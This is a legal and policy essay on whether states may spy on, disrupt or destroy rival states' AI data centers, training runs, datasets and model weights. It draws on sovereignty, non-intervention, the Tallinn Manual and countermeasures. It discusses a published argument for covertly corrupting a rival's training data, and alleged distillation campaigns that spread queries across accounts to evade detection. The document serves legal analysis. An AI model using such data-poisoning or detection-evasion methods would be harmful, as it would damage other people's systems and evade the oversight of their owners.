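# When a state may attack another state's AI models and computing infrastructure: law, escalation and precedent

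## What counts as an attack on AI infrastructure, and which law applies

AI infrastructure is the data centers, chips, power supply, data, models and services that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence. Banks, hospitals and schools depend on it, and armies and intelligence services increasingly do too. In 2026 Iran and Ukraine both sent drones against commercial data centers. No treaty specifically covers attacks on AI infrastructure, so lawyers apply general rules about force, sovereignty and war, most of which predate the technology.

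Suppose a government receives three reports about a rival. The rival has begun building a very large computing site, and analysts expect it to produce a model good enough to break into the government's own power grid. The rival's army already uses a finished model, on rented servers, to sort intercepted phone calls. And a company in the rival's capital is flooding the government's country with AI-written social media posts a month before an election. The two states are at peace. May the government act against any of these activities? Does the answer depend on whether it switches a machine off for a weekend or burns the building down?

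### The targets and their owners

The new computing site is a training cluster, a large group of linked chips that a developer uses to build a model. The army's call-sorting system uses model hosting, which means running a finished model on servers so that people and programs can use it. Both depend on files, some of which hold training data and others the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, the model. The propaganda operation is an AI content pipeline, meaning the models, accounts and websites used to produce and spread AI-generated material.

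The case for acting depends on the target. A training cluster does no harm while it is under construction, so a government that disrupts one is acting on a forecast about a model that may fall short of expectations. A hosted model is already in use. Model files are hard to eliminate because a copy in another building survives. A content pipeline may have little physical infrastructure to attack, since its operator can write posts with a model rented from a foreign company, publish them on another foreign company's platform and keep little more than a few laptops in its own country. Ukraine's president suggested that the strikes on Russian data centers had reduced bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this, as Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026).

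One building can hold several of these targets. An advanced AI data center contains specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, according to the Brookings Institution paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Some sites also run ordinary cloud services such as email and payments.

Private companies own most AI infrastructure. Industry's share of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI, reproduced by HumanProgress. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The companies that build the best-known models often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, as Epoch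 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains, and OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. These rental arrangements also change, so even a recent account of whose models a data center runs may be out of date. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its competitor xAI.

Most of this capacity does not serve frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which reports the Colossus deal, estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram. Military work runs on the same commercial machines,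 and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on shared data centers therefore endanger civilian services.

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), and those elsewhere do not always belong to the country that hosts them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public records of 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value, a figure the paper offers as a first estimate. Alibaba and ByteDance have been training models in south-east Asia to gain access to Nvidia's chips, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore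 to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Reuters added that they lease the data centers from non-Chinese owners and operators. By August 2026 Chinese cloud companies were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

Training can move this way because it doesn't need to be near users. Hosting tends to stay near them because they notice delays, but it also crosses borders. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI language model there. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a March 2026 legal analysis from Just Security, mentions this case.

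So a government that wants to stop a Chinese company's training run might have to act against a building in Malaysia owned by a firm from a third country. It may have no complaint against Malaysia, even if it has one against China. Richardson and colleagues point out that the host state, the operator's home state and the users' state can all claim legal authority over one site. An attacker could therefore wrong more than one of them.

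### From spying to destruction

A government's possible actions against an AI system can usefully be ranked by their effect on the target, regardless of method. Spying leaves the system working as before while the intruder watches or copies files, including model weights. Degrading the system leaves it running, but perhaps more slowly or with wrong answers. Disabling it stops it, but the owner can restore it without replacing anything important. Destroying it means the equipment or data is gone until someone rebuilds it, and may be gone permanently.

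The scale measures damage to the system, not harm to people. A hosted model that gives a hospital bad advice without anyone noticing is rated only as degraded, but it could hurt more patients than a model that has obviously stopped working. A wrecked building also doesn't always mean lost data. Martin reports that after the Gulf strikes, Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of its facilities, but most customers recovered theirs from copies elsewhere.

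Journalists call everything on this scale an attack, but lawyers use the word in two narrower senses. An "armed attack" is one of the gravest uses of force and gives the victim a right to use force in self-defense. In the law of armed conflict, an "attack" is any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offense or defense, so a defender's single shot at an invading tank qualifies. An operation during a war can be an attack in this second sense without being grave enough to be an armed attack. "Sabotage" is broader than either term and covers deliberate damage or disruption, by cyber or physical means, whether or not it amounts to force.

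### Four bodies of rules

The United Nations Charter of 1945 governs when states may use force. Article 2(4) prohibits member states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that relies on it must report to the Security Council immediately. The Council can order measures short of force, such as interrupting communications, or authorize military action. Any permanent member can veto such a decision, even one about its own conduct. China, Russia and the United States are permanent members, so the Council is very unlikely to approve action against an AI project in any of them.

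Much sabotage probably falls short of force, and the main rules that apply to it are customary. Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its territory and governmental functions, and the rule of non-intervention bars one state from coercing another in matters the other is free to decide for itself. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires or permits it. What governments do to one another's data centers, and the legal reasons they give for it, can therefore create rules that bind states even without a treaty.

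The general law of state responsibility determines which state is responsible for a breach of international law and whether anything excuses it. The UN's International Law Commission set out this law in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Permission under domestic law, such as a president's signed order, is no defense. A state is responsible for the acts of private hackers it hires if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

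Attribution rules also constrain a government that wants to retaliate against a rival. It has to show that the propaganda company in the rival's capital is the rival's agent, and the company's address is not enough to show this. The same articles list six circumstances that excuse an otherwise wrongful act: consent, self-defense, countermeasures, *force majeure*, distress and necessity. Consent would apply, for example, if Malaysia agreed to close a site on its territory. Anyone who helped it do so within the terms of that agreement would commit no wrong against Malaysia.

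The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies only once one state engages in hostilities with another, according to Just Security's analysts. From then on, each side may direct attacks only at military objectives, may not cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. These rules bind aggressor and victim equally. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that spells out the rules, but customary law holds them to the same core rules.

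The last relevant standards are eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, which a UN expert group agreed on in 2015. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, found no state on record as explicitly opposing them, though some doubted their legitimacy or effectiveness. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. A 2021 UN expert report leaves each state to decide which infrastructure is critical. The report's examples include energy, finance and telecommunications but not AI data centers, though a state could add them. The norm is not binding and does not cover drone attacks. It is mainly useful in diplomacy, where a victim can hold the offender to a standard that the offender has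 endorsed.

### One outage, in peace and in war

Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, imagine two data centers that draw on the same power grid. An army uses one to simulate weapons and battles, and the other runs civilian applications and stores social security records. A cyber operation against the grid affects both. They consider a version in which fires break out and another in which data is lost without a fire. The scenario is set in wartime, but the version without fire can just as well happen in peacetime.

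In peacetime the law of armed conflict does not apply, and the army's use of one site gives the outsider no right to interfere with it. A lawyer would first ask whether the effects are serious enough to count as force, which is doubtful if the outage is short, and then whether the operation violates the target state's sovereignty or coerces it, and whether the responsible state has one of the six excuses. The loss of the social security records would also be grounds for a complaint under the norm on critical infrastructure.

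Once the states are at war, the legal question is what the attacker may hit and how much harm it may cause civilians. The military site, but not the civilian one, becomes a possible target if it contributes effectively to military action and its loss offers a definite military advantage. But governments disagree about whether an outage without physical damage is an "attack" at all. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had mentioned the term in their published positions on cyber operations. Twelve took the expansive view that loss of function can be enough, six leaned toward requiring physical harm, and six had not committed themselves. On the narrow view, the proportionality rule does not apply to an outage without physical damage, and commanders owe civilians only a looser duty of "constant care". States that take the expansive view and also treat data as a legally protected object would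 have to weigh the lost records against the military gain.

Even in peacetime, a destructive operation against another state, such as the version with fires, may itself start hostilities, in which case the law of armed conflict governs it. A state can choose a proper military target, spare every civilian and still have had no right under the UN Charter to use force. A state acting in lawful self-defense can also violate the law of armed conflict by attacking a target that law protects.

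### Lawful, justified, wise

A minister who says afterwards that the country "had every right" to act may mean that the operation was lawful, morally justified, or prudent. Each claim needs its own evidence. Lawfulness depends on the rules above. Moral justification depends on whom the operation hurt, whether those people bore any responsibility for the threat, what it prevented, and whether a less harmful option was available. Prudence depends on whether the disruption worked, for how long, and what the rival did next.

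The answers can differ for the same operation. On the narrow view of "attack", a belligerent could erase thousands of pension records as a side effect of disabling a military system without having to show that the loss was proportionate, but the pensioners would still have a moral complaint. If a rival's reckless training run endangered its neighbors, but nobody could say when the harm would come, a neighbor might have a serious moral case for stopping it and still fail the legal test for self-defense, since no armed attack has occurred and none is clearly on the way. A lawful strike can also be imprudent. Just Security's analysts think that hitting a single data center would usually bring a small military advantage, even when the enemy keeps copies of its data elsewhere. A commander might reasonably decide that this gain is not worth the retaliation.

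Some of the best-known arguments for sabotaging AI projects, including the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), are mainly about prudence. MAIM is a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Even if such threats would restrain everybody, as its supporters argue, a state that carried one out might still be breaking the law.

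## Peacetime disruption short of force: sovereignty and non-intervention

A government can slow a rival's AI project remotely without damaging equipment or hurting anyone. That is probably not force, so the UN Charter's prohibition on force does not settle whether it is lawful. The customary rules on non-intervention and sovereignty might. Governments agree that coercive intervention is unlawful, though they differ on what counts as coercion. They also disagree about whether a cyber operation can break the law simply by violating another state's sovereignty.

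### The dispute over sovereignty

Some governments treat sovereignty only as a principle behind narrower prohibitions, such as those on force and intervention. Others treat it as also a rule that a state can break directly. On their view, a government that enters a foreign data center and slows its machines may commit a wrong without coercing anyone, and the victim may then be entitled to take countermeasures. If there is no such rule and the operation was not coercive, no breach has occurred, but the victim can still protest, expel diplomats or impose lawful sanctions.

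Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule prohibiting cyber operations. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, Attorney General Jeremy Wright (2018) said he was "not persuaded" that the general principle of sovereignty prohibits any cyber activity beyond what the ban on intervention covers. A later attorney general, Suella Braverman (2022), argued in *International Law in Future Frontiers* that states must clearly establish a prohibition before it binds them, and that the general concept of sovereignty is too vague to supply one. Both speeches also announced or praised British units that carry out offensive cyber operations, which a sovereignty rule would restrict.

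France takes nearly the opposite view. Its statement, reproduced in *National position of France (2019)* by the NATO-accredited Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), treats any state cyberattack on French systems as a breach of sovereignty, along with any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means. Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) explains that a cyberattack here means any operation that breaches a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so merely getting into a French system is enough. But elsewhere in the statement France writes only that cyberattacks "may" violate sovereignty, which leaves a little doubt about how absolute it means to be.

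Brazil calls sovereignty a "standalone rule", and Norway calls it both a primary rule and a principle, according to statements collected by CCDCOE. In January 2024 the African Union, which has 55 member states, took the position that "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, however little harm it does (CCDCOE, *Common position of the African Union (2024)*). The Union argues, borrowing from a judgment of the International Court of Justice, that a rule tolerating small intrusions would in practice benefit only the states powerful enough to carry them out. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) counts only France, Iran and Switzerland as earlier supporters of this "pure" version of sovereignty. Most other governments with a position required some harm before they would call an intrusion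 a violation. The Union's statement greatly increased the number of states behind the pure version, but it is a single collective text that the Union says may evolve, and few members had stated their own positions.

The American position is less clear. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that remote operations on foreign computers are not unlawful in themselves, perhaps most clearly when they have little or no effect (reproduced in CCDCOE, *National position of the United States of America (2016)*). Egan accepted that some operations short of force could be unlawful (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, moved closer to Britain's position (*DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*). Ney found too little consistent practice, followed out of a sense of legal duty, to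 conclude that customary law generally prohibits operations on foreign territory that are neither force nor intervention. Ney cited as evidence many states' silence about publicly known intrusions into their networks, but also called the law unsettled and said that the department's lawyers take sovereignty into account.

Much of this disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof, which decides the outcome because state practice is scarce and mostly secret. Braverman and Ney look for evidence that states have accepted a prohibition covering cyber operations, and don't find enough. Brazil starts from the old duty to respect other states' territory and finds too little evidence that states have made an exception for cyber operations.

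The case for Brazil's starting point is stronger. In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul cite cases in which states, tribunals and the UN Security Council condemned conduct on foreign territory as a violation of sovereignty, rather than as force or intervention. These cases are good evidence that sovereignty is a rule outside cyberspace, and governments generally agree that existing law applies inside it. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, two lawyers with Pentagon experience, replied in *Concluding Observations on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that it is too simple to treat every prejudicial act on another state's territory as a breach. They may be right, but a rule that covered only acts above a threshold of harm would meet their objection. Most states have rejected the British position, according to Lawfare's account of the debate.

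### How much harm is enough

The most influential attempt to set a threshold is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote under the CCDCOE's sponsorship. It is not binding because, as Ney points out, only states can make international law. Under the manual, a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage on another state's territory. It can also violate sovereignty by causing a loss of functionality or, even without damage, by interfering with inherently governmental functions such as elections, tax collection or national defense.

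Loss of functionality matters most for AI systems, and the experts had the most trouble agreeing on what it covers. They agreed that it includes equipment that needs repair or replacement. Some would include a machine that works again only after its owner reinstalls essential software. They could not agree on whether it includes altered or deleted data, programs that keep running but behave differently, or large but temporary outages. A careful saboteur of an AI project would probably choose one of these disputed effects.

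Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed the Tallinn Manual's approach, according to CCDCOE. Germany's statement, in the Cyber Policy Portal database, mentions damage to computer infrastructure and its physical effects on people or other infrastructure. The Czech Republic's list, which CCDCOE also reproduces, includes disruption with a significant impact on national security, the economy, public health or the environment. On that wording, an attacker could violate sovereignty without damaging any hardware if the outage was serious enough. Japan, by contrast, uses the room the Tallinn approach leaves for operations below its threshold, and its active cyberdefense framework provides for remote access to foreign systems and "neutralization measures", according to an analysis in Lawfare.

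A third edition of the manual might settle some of these points. By 2021 the CCDCOE had launched the project and asked experts around the world for comments, and Schmitt had agreed to direct it again, as the University of Reading announced. The edition still appears to be unfinished, so lawyers continue to argue from the 2017 text. They can compare that text with more government statements than the original experts could. The CCDCOE's database covered 35 states by 2025, plus the common positions of the African and European Unions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit 2025 Update Strengthens Global Legal Framework for Cybersecurity* (2025).

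### Why spying is different

Stealing a model's weights could harm a rival far more than delaying its training by a few weeks. Yet the United States holds that international law does not prohibit espionage in itself, even when the spy intrudes on foreign territory. Ney's reasons are that no treaty forbids espionage and that so many states practice it that there can hardly be a customary rule against it. Most states have domestic laws against spying, but these concern what a state may do to a captured spy, not whether one government has wronged another.

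Under the Tallinn tests, copying a file usually violates neither sovereignty nor the rule against intervention. Copying leaves the original in place and the system working, so it causes no damage or loss of function. Spying is also not normally coercive, and Braverman uses coercion to distinguish unlawful intervention from ordinary information-gathering.

France and the African Union would still object, since the intruder has entered the system. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that such intrusions violate sovereignty even when they do no harm, and that the African Union's statement makes the opposite view very hard to sustain. That seems too strong. The statement is good evidence of what African governments think the law is, but decades of spying by states elsewhere also matter. That practice is ambiguous, though, because governments hide their spying, which they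 don't usually do when exercising a right.

Even on the American view, the tolerance extends only to collecting information. If an intruder copies a training dataset and then corrupts it, the argument for tolerating the copying doesn't apply to the corruption.

### Intervention: a protected choice and coercion

The standard definition of intervention comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which concerned American support for rebels in Nicaragua. Under that judgment, an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion to affect a decision that the target state may make freely. The court's examples were decisions about a state's political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy.

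Lawyers often call these matters the *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain. Britain has named energy supply, essential medical care, economic stability and elections as areas where cyber operations could amount to intervention. The United States has named elections and public health. AI development is on neither list, but a national plan to build an AI industry looks like an economic policy choice, and a government could reasonably claim protection for it. Private ownership wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the U.S. Department of Defense, said in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* (2023) that health care could belong to the reserved domain even where private companies provide most of it.

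Krass also observed that the reserved domain depends on what states have promised one another. If governments signed a treaty limiting the size of training runs, a run that broke the limit would no longer fall within a state's reserved domain.

Coercion is the harder element. On a narrow account, a state coerces another only if it tries to compel a particular act or omission, such as postponing an election. Britain prefers a broader account, under which depriving a state of control over a protected matter is enough, even if nobody can identify a specific decision that the victim was forced to make. This account partly fills the gap that Britain leaves by rejecting a sovereignty rule. Krass objected that treating loss of control, "without more", as coercion could make almost any disruptive operation an intervention, including one whose effects on the target state were unintended.

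The African Union defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain another state's will. The restraint can be partial, the attempt can fail, and a threat can be enough. France's stated position goes further. It regards digital interference that harms or may harm the country's political, economic, social or cultural system as a possible violation, and the passage that says so doesn't mention coercion.

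Krass left open whether coercion has to succeed, but gave good reasons to think it does not. If it did, a state would lose its legal complaint when its defenses worked, and the same act could be lawful against one country and unlawful against another.

### Corn and Jensen's case for corrupting training data

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, both law professors and former military lawyers, have applied these rules to AI directly. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They summarize the argument in a post for West Point's Lieber Institute, *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, and say there that they are not advocating such operations. It runs roughly as follows:

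1. AI development depends on large and accurate datasets, and even small changes to the data can alter how a system behaves.
2. Corrupting data would be unlikely to amount to a use of force.
3. Below that level the main restraint is the rule on intervention. Whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome, and some operations would not be meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative.
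4. No rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, just as no rule makes espionage unlawful in itself.
5. Therefore a carefully designed operation could impede China's progress in AI without breaking international law.

Corn and Jensen also concede that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, and in most cases isn't an intervention against the United States. The United States therefore could not claim self-defense and would usually have no right to countermeasures, so the sabotage would have to be lawful without either justification.

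It is plausible that small changes to data can have large effects, but this makes it harder to argue that such sabotage falls short of force, because the saboteur may not know what the effects will be. A dataset that a company collected for a chatbot may later help train a medical system, and someone might be hurt. The argument is still reasonable for most civilian data. It is weaker for military data, since France says that penetrating military systems to compromise French defenses could count as force even without physical damage.

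The argument about coercion is weaker. Corn and Jensen look to the intended outcome, which here is to hold China back in a technology that its government has publicly decided to lead by 2030. Sabotage for that purpose may still be lawful on the narrow account of coercion, because China remains free to choose its AI policy and only gets worse results from it. If nobody in Beijing knows about the sabotage, it is also hard to say that it compelled a decision. On the British account, an operation serious enough to set back the national program might well deprive China of control over an economic choice. Corn and Jensen's wording, which includes depriving China of a "protected prerogative", is close to the British account.

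So the operation is easiest to defend when it affects one company or dataset and does little to change the strategic balance. If it worked well enough to matter in the competition between the two countries, China would have a much better claim that the United States had intervened. China would probably make that claim anyway. *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* finds that China's approach to non-intervention varies with who is interfering with whom, in what context and for what purpose.

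The post's larger gap is that it never considers whether violating sovereignty is a separate wrong. It goes from force to intervention and then concludes that operations which avoid both "would not otherwise be barred by international law". The omission may be a matter of space, since the abstract of the full chapter lists sovereignty among its topics. Corn's view is known from the exchange with Schmitt and Vihul, which took place when Corn was the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. Ney later turned the 2020 speech into an essay, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, and thanks Corn among others for helping to prepare it, so the essay isn't wholly independent support for Corn's position.

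Readers who accept a sovereignty rule can't accept Corn and Jensen's conclusion as it stands. France and the African Union would find a breach as soon as the saboteur got into the system. Under the Tallinn tests, a narrower and less certain version of the conclusion could hold, because corrupted data may leave every machine running and the experts never agreed on whether that violates sovereignty.

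The comparison with espionage doesn't establish that peacetime sabotage is lawful, because victims don't generally tolerate sabotage as they do spying. Corn and Jensen show that states have often sabotaged one another in peacetime, but this doesn't show that states accept the practice as lawful. In one of Corn and Jensen's examples, Germany bombed an American munitions depot at Black Tom, in New York harbor, in 1916. The United States pursued Germany over the bombing for years, and in 1939 a claims commission held Germany liable, though under the terms of a peace treaty.

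### Four operations judged by their effects

In each of the following cases, we assume that investigators have traced a remote operation to a foreign government and that the government cannot excuse it as a countermeasure or on any other ground.

In the first case, a private company loses three weeks of work on a training run. Its chips are undamaged, and it resumes from a saved copy. France and the African Union would call this a breach of sovereignty if the outsider entered the system. Britain would ask only whether the operation was coercive, and delaying one company's product by three weeks probably isn't. The Tallinn experts would disagree among themselves, since the loss was real but temporary. If the company was training the model for the army, though, the target state could argue that the operation interfered with national defense, which would not require showing lasting damage.

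If the foreign government tells the rival to abandon the project or expect another interruption next month, it is openly trying to compel a decision, which satisfies even the narrow account of coercion. This is a problem for deterrence schemes such as MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage threats, because a threat can only deter a rival that hears it.

In the second case, an outsider corrupts a civilian dataset. If the dataset contains photographs of shoes for an online shop, the effect on any protected matter is slight, and the legal complaint rests almost entirely on sovereignty. If it contains scans that a public health service uses to train a diagnostic model, the target state has more grounds for complaint. Health belongs to the reserved domain in both the British and the American accounts, and the Czech list covers significant harm to public health. Corn and Jensen are right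 that it matters whether the data is public or private, but only for deciding what the operation affected. The target state would still have to show coercion. An outsider who wanted only to spoil a commercial product, and did not know that hospitals used the data, is the kind of unwitting offender Krass worried about.

Suppose a foreign state takes a public chatbot offline for a weekend, annoying most users and losing some businesses money. France would find a breach of sovereignty because the system was unavailable. The African Union's statement is less clear if the state caused the outage without entering the system, because its flat prohibition concerns unauthorized access. Whether a short outage is a breach under the Tallinn tests is disputed, and there is little sign of coercion.

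That assessment depends on who was using the chatbot. If a tax office or an ambulance dispatcher ran its service on the same model, the outage could fall within Braverman's examples of likely intervention, which include disruption of tax collection and of systems that control emergency medical transport. Since one model may serve thousands of businesses and public bodies, the government that switches it off may not know which of these cases it is in until afterwards. (If the chatbot's purpose was propaganda, further considerations apply, which a later section takes up.)

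In the last case, an outsider disables a Chinese company's model running in a Malaysian data center for a few days, and other customers in the building also lose service. Malaysia has the most obvious sovereignty complaint because the servers are on its territory, although the quarrel is with China. China may also have one if the outage has effects in China. France claims protection against any digital effects that a state produces on French territory, and the African Union says that loss or impairment of functionality in a third state may violate that state's sovereignty. China could also allege intervention, and the location of the servers is not decisive for that claim.

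On the British view, the outsider may have done Malaysia no legal wrong, even though it disabled machines there without asking, because it isn't trying to coerce Malaysia into anything. Governments that host other countries' AI systems therefore have a reason to prefer a sovereignty rule. The Netherlands, where the Israeli military reportedly kept intercepted calls and ran a language model, is one of the states that have endorsed the Tallinn approach.

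Ney says American military lawyers ask where a target is, whether an operation involves several locations and, in some situations, whether the states involved have consented. If Malaysia consented, it would have no complaint of its own, but China could still complain of intervention.

Malaysia might also refuse. States have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, and the African Union interprets this as a duty to take feasible measures once a state knows or should know of such an act. But running or training a powerful model is not in itself wrongful, so another state that merely fears what the model might do can't demand that Malaysia shut it down. Even if someone were using the Malaysian servers to attack that state's networks, the African Union's position is that the state could not carry out its own law enforcement in Malaysia.

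## Countermeasures and necessity: excuses for an otherwise unlawful disruption

A government that breaches another state's sovereignty, or unlawfully coerces it, may still have an excuse. If it was responding to an earlier unlawful act by that state, it can defend the disruption as a countermeasure. If it had no other way to avert a disaster, it can plead necessity, even against a state that has done nothing wrong.

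Lawyers still test both excuses against the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), in which the International Court of Justice rejected both. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and later pleaded necessity, arguing that the project endangered its environment. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river, and Slovakia, which inherited the project, defended the diversion partly as a countermeasure. The court found that both sides had broken the law.

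### What a countermeasure may do

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that a state may take to make another state stop its own unlawful act and repair the harm, but not to punish it. The International Law Commission's commentary on these rules, printed with later court decisions under the heading *Countermeasures*, describes it as the temporary suspension of an obligation owed to the wrongdoer. The injured state must meet that obligation again once the wrongdoer complies.

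A state can't take a countermeasure in advance. A rival that is building a training cluster it might misuse next year has not yet done anything that would justify one.

Countermeasures may not involve force. An arbitral tribunal affirmed this in 2007 when it rejected Suriname's argument that its military action against Guyana was a countermeasure. A government that burns down a data center therefore can't justify it as a countermeasure, whatever the rival state did first.

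### The distillation accusations

A recent American accusation against Chinese companies is a good test of the remaining conditions. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies had allegedly sent millions of requests to models such as Claude and ChatGPT since at least late 2024, spreading them across accounts and platforms to avoid detection. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models.

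The White House had already accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes. They objected to its scale and to the extraction of restricted capabilities.

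China rejected all of this the next day. Its commerce ministry said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, and said some American firms had distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

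The American agencies responded by recommending better safeguards and more information sharing. If the United States had also remotely disabled the companies' training servers for a month, could it have called this a countermeasure?

### Whether anyone broke international law

The United States would first need to identify an international obligation that China owed it and had broken. The advisory says that the companies violated American AI companies' terms of use, which are private contracts. Breaking them may give Anthropic or OpenAI a claim in court, but it doesn't by itself wrong the United States.

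A violation of sovereignty is a possible basis for countermeasures. France and the African Union, which object even to harmless intrusions, might object to a foreign government using disguised accounts to get into American models. The United States would struggle to make this argument because it tolerates espionage and remote operations itself. The querying also left the American models working, so it doesn't meet the Tallinn Manual's tests of damage and lost functionality. An intervention claim would fail because the querying wasn't coercive.

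A claim based on intellectual property looks more promising. The World Trade Organization's agreement on the subject requires members to protect trade secrets, and the United States could argue that China had failed to do so. It would have to show that answers sold to millions of customers contained a secret, which might be possible for reasoning that the companies deliberately conceal. But even a good claim would not justify disabling servers. WTO members have to take such disputes through the organization's procedure, and according to the commentary, they need its authorization before they retaliate.

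In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents also agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. That pledge fits the accusation fairly well, but it was a political commitment, and breaking one is not a wrongful act in law.

The proposed countermeasure would therefore probably be unlawful. An honest mistake would not excuse it, since a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the United States disabled the servers and was wrong about the law, it would be in breach of international law, and China could take countermeasures in response.

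### Whether it is China's act

Even if distillation broke an international obligation, the United States would have to show that China was responsible for it. The International Law Commission (2007) sets out the rules of attribution in Articles 4 to 11. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, bodies that exercise governmental authority, and private agents that it instructs, directs or controls. It is also responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

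The advisory's claims fall short of this because neither awareness nor encouragement amounts to control. The advisory says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and Johnson reports that Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, although Washington had financed, trained and equipped them, because nobody had shown that it controlled the operations in question. Under that standard, a ministry's order to extract a particular capability for the army would be enough, but a general policy of favoring AI companies is far from enough.

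China's reply doesn't change this. The commerce ministry defended distillation as an industry practice, but a state can approve of what companies do without adopting it as its own conduct. The ministry also denied the accusations.

The United States could instead accuse China of knowingly letting the companies use its territory for wrongful acts. That claim would depend heavily on what China knew, and the distillation would still have to have violated a right of the United States. In 2021 the United States also said that it had not found enough state practice to show that states have a general legal duty to prevent harmful cyber activity from their territory.

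### Demand, notice and an offer to talk

Before acting, an injured state must demand that the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm. It must also announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. A state that has already negotiated over the dispute in detail will usually have made that demand.

A published accusation isn't necessarily a demand. MeriTalk reports that CISA addressed its call for immediate action to AI companies. According to TechRadar, the State Department told diplomats around the world to raise distillation with their foreign counterparts. American diplomats may have put a demand to Beijing in private, and if they haven't, they easily could. The American and Chinese presidents have agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, so the United States could offer to negotiate without setting up a new channel.

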